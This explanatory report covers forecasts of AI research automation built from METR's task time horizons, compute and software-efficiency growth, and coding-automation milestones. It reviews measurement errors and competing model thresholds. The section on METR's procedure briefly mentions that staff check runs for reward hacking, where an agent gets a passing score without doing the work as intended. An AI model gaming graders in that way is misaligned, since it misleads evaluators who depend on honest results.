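# Forecasting the automation of AI research from compute growth and task time horizons

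## Background: time horizons, effective compute and the forecasting chain

AI companies employ people to improve AI systems. Much of that work is programming, and AI systems already do a growing share of it. A forecast of AI research automation is an estimate of when AI systems will do all of the coding and, later, all of the research, including choosing what to study. Forecasters care about the date because AI that can improve AI might make progress much faster than human researchers can.

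Earlier forecasters mostly estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, often by comparison with the human brain, and then asked when developers would have that much. Since 2025, several groups have also used the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps without human help.) Task length and the computation that goes into AI have both grown exponentially for years, and the newer forecasts link the two trends and extrapolate them.

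### Time horizons

The measure of task length comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks and recorded how often AI agents succeeded at the same tasks. The tasks range from three-second questions, such as which of four files is a shell script, to projects of eight hours and more. One task, which took the humans 56 minutes, is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, using conversion rules that the programmer has to infer from example files.

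Agents do well on the short tasks and badly on the long ones. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, so its estimated chance of success on a task as long as the data conversion was slightly below 50%.

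The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about five times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking every result. Two forecasts can look further apart than they are if one uses 50% horizons and the other uses 80% horizons.

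A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work an agent can do, based on how long that work takes a human. People often misread it as the time an agent can run on its own, but agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A long task in this sense is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

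A model can succeed consistently at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people as new to the project as a freelancer or new hire would be, so an eight-hour horizon represents well under a day's work for an employee who knows the code. The estimates also have wide error margins, especially for the newest systems.

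### Training compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Developers have two broad ways to build a more capable system. They can use more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Or they can find better methods, such as a better network design or better data, so that each operation yields more capability. Software efficiency measures progress in methods relative to a base year. A value of 5 means that developers can reach the same capability with a fifth of the compute needed in the base year.

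Effective compute is the product of the two:

$$E = C \times S$$

where $C$ is training compute and $S$ is software efficiency. Put another way, it is the amount of compute that developers would need to match a current system if they still used the base year's methods.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses near-term growth rates of 2.6 times a year for compute and 5 times a year for software efficiency. At those rates, a company that trains a system with $10^{26}$ FLOP in the base year would progress as follows.

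| | Training compute (FLOP) | Software efficiency | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | $1 \times 10^{26}$ | 1 | $1 \times 10^{26}$ |
| One year later | $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 5 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Two years later | $6.8 \times 10^{26}$ | 25 | $1.7 \times 10^{28}$ |

After two years the company uses just under seven times as much compute as at the start, but with its old methods it would have needed 169 times as much to build the same system. Most of the growth in effective compute in this example therefore comes from software. The same is true in most simulations of the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a much more detailed forecast from the AI Futures Project, which also published the AI 2027 scenario.

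Software efficiency is also the harder of the two factors to measure. An outsider can estimate training compute from chips and budgets, but has to infer software efficiency by comparing systems that differ in many ways at once. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that software efficiency grows about 3.5 times a year. With that rate in place of Kwa's, effective compute in the example grows about 9 times a year instead of 13. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a figure in between, about 10 times a year. Over five years, the difference between software efficiency growth of 3.5 times a year and Kwa's 5 compounds to a factor of six.

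### The chain that the models share

Most of the forecasting models consist of some version of the same five links.

1. **Research raises software efficiency.** The inputs are labour and experiment compute, meaning the compute that a company spends on testing ideas and not on training the final system or serving users. Several of the models borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones: $dS/dt = R \times S^{1-\beta}$, where $R$ is research input and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $S$ gives a growth rate of $R \times S^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is above zero, a constant research effort produces ever slower growth, and the effort has to keep rising just to hold the pace.
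2. **Software efficiency times training compute gives effective compute**, as in the table.
3. **Effective compute gives a time horizon.** Whitfill and colleagues write this as $Y = F(E)$, with $Y$ for the horizon, and argue that $F$ is close to a power law. Under a power law, every tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
4. **The forecaster compares the horizon with a milestone**, such as AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecast date is the date when the projected horizon reaches the length that the milestone demands. What that length should be is largely a matter of judgement.
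5. **AI help feeds back into research.** More capable systems take over more of the research work, which raises the labour input in the first link.

The fifth link turns the chain into a loop. In Kwa's version, AI does a fraction $f$ of all research tasks in negligible time and people do the rest. Because people can concentrate on the remaining $1-f$ of the tasks, work gets done $1/(1-f)$ times as fast, which is twice as fast if AI handles half of the tasks and ten times as fast if it handles 90%. METR's note puts $f$ between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times. AI progress as a whole speeds up by less than this because experiments still need compute.

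There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

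### The straight line and what it leaves out

The simplest forecast skips nearly all of this. It plots each system's time horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where every equal step upwards multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and the forecaster extends the line with a ruler. As a formula:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

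Here $H_0$ is the horizon today, $t$ is the time from now and $D$ is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growing from 50 minutes in early 2025 to a month of human work (167 hours) is a 200-fold increase, which takes 7.6 doublings. At seven months each, that is about four and a half years, so the trend reaches one month in the second half of 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031.

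The date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives autumn 2027. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the more recent doubling time at about four months.

In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, set her median guess at 24 hours in case the trend had steepened. By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take that number literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

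The line is still useful. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start", but the same group lists three important things that the line leaves out.

The inputs to AI progress may grow more slowly in future. Compute and research staff have both expanded very quickly, but companies could run into limits on chip production, investment, energy or hiring, which would slow the growth of time horizons. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon. They attribute the horizon's steady growth to steady growth in compute, and neither is guaranteed to continue as time passes.

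The fifth link of the chain is that AI speeds up the research that produces it, which makes the line curve upwards. This speed-up was probably already above zero when the AI Futures Project published its list in December 2025, although the group called its size unclear.

The last omission is the possibility that doublings get easier even if AI gives researchers no help. The argument for this is partly conceptual. If AI systems one day outperform people at tasks of every length, their time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the curve would have to steepen at some point. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time or less effective compute than the one before. The group concedes that the question is confusing and that the answer depends on how one interprets long horizons.

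AI assistance and easier doublings both make the horizon grow faster, but they act on different links in the chain. AI assistance makes a given level of effective compute arrive sooner, while easier doublings mean that the same level produces a longer horizon. A steeper line on METR's chart could come from either one, or from a temporary surge in some kind of spending, and the chart alone isn't enough to tell which.

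### Four forecasting models

The four main models differ in which of these omissions they address. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, working with the forecasting firm FutureSearch, published the first, *Timelines Forecast*, in April 2025 alongside the AI 2027 scenario. *Timelines Forecast* starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, extends it with a median initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and allows both for AI speed-ups and for doublings that get easier or harder.

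In November 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined the risk that inputs will grow more slowly. Their model uses projected compute spending to project time horizons. It deliberately leaves out feedback from AI labour, because they assume that experiment compute, not human or AI researchers, limits the search for better methods.

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 as the successor to the AI 2027 forecast. It contains all five links and also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The group has revised the model through 2026 and now gives the third link less weight. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,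 write that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human programmers.

Kwa had gone further in February 2026 with a model that uses effective compute to predict the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, without using the time horizon. Kwa led the work that introduced the time horizon, but he dropped it from this model because he suspects it is too poorly defined to determine whether its growth is superexponential. His model has 8 parameters, compared with the 33 he counts in the AI Futures Model.

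## How METR measures time horizons and how precise the numbers are

Forecasters extend METR's trend by starting from the horizon of the best current system and projecting forward with the doubling time. METR is much more certain of the doubling time than of any single horizon because of how it collects the data.

### From timed humans to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's full procedure. The researchers assembled 170 tasks: 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems with eight hours allotted to each. A program scores every task.

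METR then hired software engineers, machine learning specialists and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

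Each AI agent attempts the same tasks, with about eight runs per task. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for the research problems is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. More recently, METR has used six runs per task, and its staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work as intended.

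METR then fits each agent's S-shaped curve by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and the fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, is the steepness of the curve. Solving for $p = 0.8$ gives the 80% horizon:

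$$h_{80} = h \, e^{-1.39/\beta}$$

An agent with a steep curve has an 80% horizon close to its 50% horizon. A shallow curve puts them far apart.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. It does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, stress this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For this reason they do not challenge the exponential growth, although they found several faults in METR's curve fitting.

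### Doubling times from 2025 to late 2026

The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The newest system in the data, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which was so far above the trend that the gap was probably not due to chance.

METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite. The table gives the doubling times on both suites, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

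| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their earlier scores. For models since 2023, the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but the size of the change shows that the estimated growth rate is sensitive to the choice of tasks, even when most of them stay the same.

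By May 2026 even this suite was too easy, and METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

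That is about 110 days, which lies between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that growth sped up again during 2026. It looks more like the continuation of a fast trend that began around 2024. (Why the trend became faster is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models were failing too few of the old ones. The longer tasks make a figure like 27 hours possible.

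### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Suppose that every horizon METR has published is too high by the same factor $k$. On a logarithmic chart, all the points then sit too high by the same distance. The slope is still right, and the only harm to a forecast is that the true date is later by

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 k$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. With $D$ at 3.6 months, a twofold error costs 3.6 months and a tenfold error costs a year. This is an error in the level.

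An error in the trend's slope shifts the forecast date more the further away the target is. Going from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which is slightly under two years at 3.6 months per doubling and more than three and a half years at seven months. Misjudging the trend therefore distorts a forecast much more than measuring the horizon badly.

METR's confidence interval for each model mostly reflects uncertainty about the overall level of the time horizons rather than their trend. To compute the intervals, METR samples task families, tasks and runs from the data with replacement, refits the curve, and repeats this 10,000 times. A sample with unusually hard tasks lowers the estimated horizons of all models together. This is why Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

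The intervals widened as models failed fewer of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the original suite gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20. In METR's note on the limits of the method, a METR researcher said they did not know whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. The additional long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed that interval considerably, but Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which kept Cotra from taking its 12-hour estimate literally. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November pace.

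The uncertainty range is lopsided because the suite has few long tasks. Some of the random draws contain hardly any tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so the fitted curve does not fall to 50% until task lengths far beyond those in the suite. A forecast that extrapolates from the newest model's horizon alone starts from the least certain point on the chart.

### The human times

METR could not get a valid timing for every task, sometimes because nobody finished or too few people did. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than the result of timed attempts. The gaps are worst among the long tasks, which matter most for current models. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The obstacle is largely the time required. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200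 hours, more than all the attempts in the original study combined.

If the experts guess too high on some tasks and too low on others, the errors largely cancel. A consistent bias on the long tasks would distort the measured doubling time. For example, if METR recorded a rise from 1 hour to 16 hours over 14.4 months, that would be four doublings of 3.6 months each. But if the tasks labelled 16 hours actually take people 8 hours, there were only three doublings, of 4.8 months each.

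METR replies that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much. This holds for the long-run trend, because a factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and one false doubling among 13 changes the doubling time by only 8%. But forecasters now mostly use the recent trend, which covers a much narrower range, so the same error would matter more. METR acknowledges this in its note, citing a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who remarked that if METR has consistently misjudged the long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

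Another weakness is that METR leaves failed attempts out of the averages. About half of the 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than a minute failed, and METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on LessWrong, included the failures and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. It also allowed for the uncertainty in tasks with few or no timings, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

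METR may have assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks, but he could not test for this bias because METR has not released the data. Their fast times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so the measured horizons of recent models would be too low and the true growth faster than the chart shows. This possible bias and the guessed times for long tasks are the two doubts about human times that could change the slope.

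The choice of whom to time also matters, mainly for the level of the time horizon. When METR tested models on a few real issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The experiment was small, but if that ratio held for longer work, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's time. In the formula above, switching from contractor time to maintainer time adds 8 to 15 months at the current pace.

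### The fitted curve

METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, $h$ and $\beta$, to fit an agent's results on tasks of every length. The agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall even when the agent improves.

A model's 80% horizon can be shorter than its predecessor's even if the model is no worse at any task. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and its successor is equally good at short tasks and better at long ones. The extra successes on long tasks raise the 50% horizon to, say, 120 minutes, but they also make the curve shallower. If $\beta$ falls from 0.86 to 0.5, the formula gives the successor an 80% horizon of 7.5 minutes, a drop of more than a third.

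METR acknowledges the problem and says a more flexible curve would be better. It gives several reasons for not using one, including that the suite has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. A simpler fix is to use one value of $\beta$ for all models. The 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so one cannot fall while the other rises. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicts held-out results better than METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures. However, the 80% horizon then provides no information about a model's reliability beyond what the 50% horizon provides.

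The fit has had ordinary mistakes in it as well. METR corrected one in March 2026 that had affected its published horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian's larger complaint is that METR assumes difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Under this assumption, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is as big a step for an AI as going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, since both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted the shape of this relation to the data, difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly in a straight line elsewhere, which makes the first step much easier than the second.

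This matters for the slope of the trend, because the best models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. GPT-4 started at under four minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. In a trend fitted from 2023, the first three or so doublings, which took models up to 30 minutes, may have been easy to achieve. If the fast trend depended on them, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, and so far it has not. The time horizon doubled another 3.6 times in about a year, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

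### Clean tasks and real work

The most common objection to METR's chart is that its tasks are unrealistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart widely, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Most of those workers do nothing like METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions, have a program that checks the answer, and involve no colleagues.

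METR agrees with much of this. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In later work, METR found that success rates drop substantially when scoring is holistic rather than done by a program. Horizons also vary by field. They are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, partly because models process images poorly. The idea of a horizon seems not to apply to one set of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no relation between a job's price, which ought to track the hours involved, and the chance that a model would succeed. METR does not explain this result in its note.

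The November 2026 update addressed the criticism. Models usually matched or beat the skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks but trailed them on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its staff's job, and according to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime sceptic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Still, METR finds that models are improving on work that is hard to score.

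Trials on real office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates the gap between horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and horizons in real work, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. By his calculation, the extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he estimates an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours and a horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's real work.

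The comparison has two weaknesses. Naam's long horizons come from a conversion that starts with Epoch's index, a score built from many benchmarks, rather than from METR measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could have completed as given. METR notes that if 2% of the tasks in a test are broken, every model's 99% horizon will be zero. By the same logic, if more than a fifth of a company's requests are impossible or too vague, even a perfect worker would have an 80% horizon of zero. Naam discusses this objection, and impossible tasks could explain part of the gap. They seem less likely to explain Hong's result, where the standard was what Epoch expects of its own employees.

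If the gap between tests and real work is constant, a forecast will have the wrong level but the right growth rate. The error in level is still large, since a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. The growth rate is wrong only if the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues looked for this in 2025 and found that performance on the messier half of their tasks had improved about as fast as on the cleaner half. But that evidence stops in early 2025, and the gap could have widened since, because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade and now do so extensively. METR acknowledges in its note that to build gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, it would have to make them more realistic than the ones companies train on, which is hard.

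Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, especially since the kind of work that staff give to AI may have changed during that time.

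## Superhuman coding and the time horizon that would mark it

To get a date from a trend in time horizons, a forecaster must first choose the horizon that would mark the milestone. Forecasters have defined their milestones fairly precisely, but their estimates of the horizon an AI would have on reaching them range from a month to more than a hundred years of human work.

### Three milestones

Lifland and Jurkovic built their April 2025 forecast around the superhuman coder. A company has one when 5% of its compute is enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. The agents have to cover every specialty in the company and implement experiments, but they don't have to think of the experiments or decide which ones to run.

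The AI Futures Model uses an easier milestone, the automated coder. In plain terms, a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). For its calculations, the AI Futures Project uses a thought experiment in which a present-day company removes all its human coders and lets the AI use 5% of its compute. The AI qualifies if the company then works as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. Human coders can still be useful at that point, as Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

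An automated coder has to match the present staff, while a superhuman coder has to match a staff in which everyone is as good as the best coder, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies. Lifland converts speed into an equivalent number of workers by squaring it, so the speed and copies together amount to 30 × 30² = 27,000 times as much labour. In April 2025 he guessed that a company could cross this gap in about seven months. He later corrected a mistake in his reasoning, which raised the estimate to about nine months or nearly two years, depending on the data he used.

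A superhuman AI researcher must qualify as an automated coder and also have research taste. Using 1% of the company's compute, it must choose and interpret experiments as well as a research staff whose members were all as good as the company's top researcher. An earlier definition also required the 30-fold speed and the 30 copies, but the AI Futures Project has dropped both requirements.

An AI that writes all of a company's code, but only from human specifications, is a hard case. The share of code it writes doesn't settle whether it counts as a superhuman coder. Commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the model's announcement, Kwa reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, believes AI already wrote over 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, though most of that code was of low value.

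Who writes the specifications matters more. If a researcher describes an experiment and the AI does everything from there, the AI can qualify as either kind of coder. If engineers first have to turn the idea into detailed instructions and tests, they are still doing part of the coding job. Lifland and Jurkovic treat delivering a large project from a vague description, without anyone supplying tests, as a separate hurdle. Lifland's median estimate of the time needed to clear it was six months, and the FutureSearch forecasters' median was 18 months. An AI that hasn't cleared it could still count as an automated coder, but only if the researchers could write the instructions themselves without slowing the company down.

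An AI could be as good as the best engineer but take a lot of compute to run. A company with 100 engineers would need to run 3,000 fast copies on 5% of its compute to have a superhuman coder. If that 5% could run only 100 copies at human speed, the company would have an automated coder but not a superhuman one. If it could run only ten, the company would have neither, unless its best engineer was worth ten ordinary ones.

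An AI that codes perfectly but picks poor experiments can be a superhuman coder, and therefore an automated coder, but not a superhuman AI researcher. People would still have to direct the research. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but their definition does not require it.

One reader of the Q1 update objected that no company will actually face the choice in the layoff test. Until well after the milestone, giving up either its engineers or its AI would probably put a company out of business. Forecasters who disagreed about whether an automated coder existed therefore could not settle the question by watching what companies do. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the problem but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

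The exact definition of the milestone may not change the forecast date much. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading company would be better off firing everyone working on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives about a 26% chance to a much stricter condition, that firing them all would slow the research by only about 5%.

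### From a milestone to a number

No AI has yet replaced a coding staff, so nobody can measure the horizon of one that could. In 2025, Lifland estimated that an AI could probably automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently do real-world tasks that take the best people six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He converted this into a horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. These figures are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

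The conversion multiplies the horizon by 20, mainly because METR's tasks give the agent clearer feedback than real work does, and because the people METR timed were new to the code and were not the very best coders. Lifland also allowed for some of METR's scoring programs being unrealistically strict, which lowers the multiplier.

Lifland set the reliability at 80% as a compromise. An AI with the same balance of skills as human coders would need slightly less than 50%, partly because METR's human times come only from successful attempts. But the AI systems of 2025 had much more uneven skills. A system that failed a task at human speed would usually still fail if given ten times as long, so Lifland thought such a system might need more than 90%. He expected an AI near the milestone to be better at planning and at correcting its own mistakes. The 80% level was also practical because METR publishes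 data for it.

For the same milestone, Jurkovic required a horizon of only 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two work-years. METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. However, many of the testers' failures had little to do with the task, which weakens this argument. Jurkovic also thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues, which is plausible but less than the definition requires.

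The estimates have since moved further apart. Lifland now requires a time horizon of 125 years for the automated coder, over twelve times his 2025 figure, although the milestone is if anything easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wrote in December 2025 that he was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or 100 years would be needed. His median was three years, which he had cut to one by April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

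There is a reasonable case for the cut, because if a model is more useful than he expected at its measured horizon, full automation may need a shorter horizon than he had thought. But the adjustment rests on an impression, and Opus 4.6 also brought his forecast forward by extending the fast trend in measured horizons.

### What the choice does to the date

If the horizon starts at 27 hours, the longest that METR reported in November 2026, and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach one work-year (2,000 hours) after 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, in autumn 2028. It would reach a hundred work-years after 12.9 doublings, or 46 months, in autumn 2030.

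However, 27 hours is a 50% horizon, while the forecasters' requirements are for 80% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, as it usually has been, it starts at 5.4 hours. Reaching each requirement then takes 2.3 more doublings, which makes every date a little over eight months later.

| Required horizon | Hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Months from 27 hours (50% horizon) | Months from 5.4 hours (80% horizon) |
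|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 | 31 |
| 3 years | 6,000 | 7.8 | 28 | 36 |
| 10 years | 20,000 | 9.5 | 34 | 43 |
| 100 years | 200,000 | 12.9 | 46 | 55 |

A hundredfold disagreement about the target time horizon therefore moves the forecast date by two years. That is a large shift for this kind of forecast, but much smaller than one might expect from a hundredfold gap.

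The effect is even smaller in the AI Futures Model. In April 2026, Lifland took Kokotajlo's settings, changed the doubling time to 4.5 months, his own estimate, and then raised the required horizon from one year to 125 years. Raising the horizon delayed the automated coder by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the increase of about seven doublings would take about 31 months, but later doublings come faster in the model.

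Kokotajlo's cut in the required time horizon from three years to one can't have mattered very much either. It removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time of four months. His median for the automated coder moved by about a year and a half in that update, so most of the change came from other factors, including his switch to a faster doubling time.

### Clean tasks and tasks that AI can check

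Lifland's factor of 20 for the difference between METR's tasks and real work lies between two later, rough estimates. Naam's comparison with company data implied a factor of 33 to 41. Greenblatt thinks that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's, and that the gap is not growing rapidly. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of three in less than six months. The cleanness of METR's tasks alone does not justify a threshold of 125 years, since that would take a factor of 250 starting from six months of real work.

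One reader argued for a lower requirement because METR had tested most agents with only basic scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Better scaffolding could split a large project into parts and catch errors early, letting a model with a modest measured horizon complete much longer tasks. The AI Futures Project agreed that a small reduction would be reasonable. It also noted that METR has since compared other scaffolding, including Claude Code, and is now more confident that METR's own scaffolding brings out what the models can do.

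Greenblatt drew on his work with these tools to estimate time horizons for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas, such as writing a faster drop-in replacement for an existing program, or one with an extra feature. As of March 2026, he estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon on such tasks of somewhere between a month and several years, if they could spend as much as a human would cost. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected the ratio to be four. He predicted that the horizon on these easily checked tasks would reach years to decades by the end of 2026.

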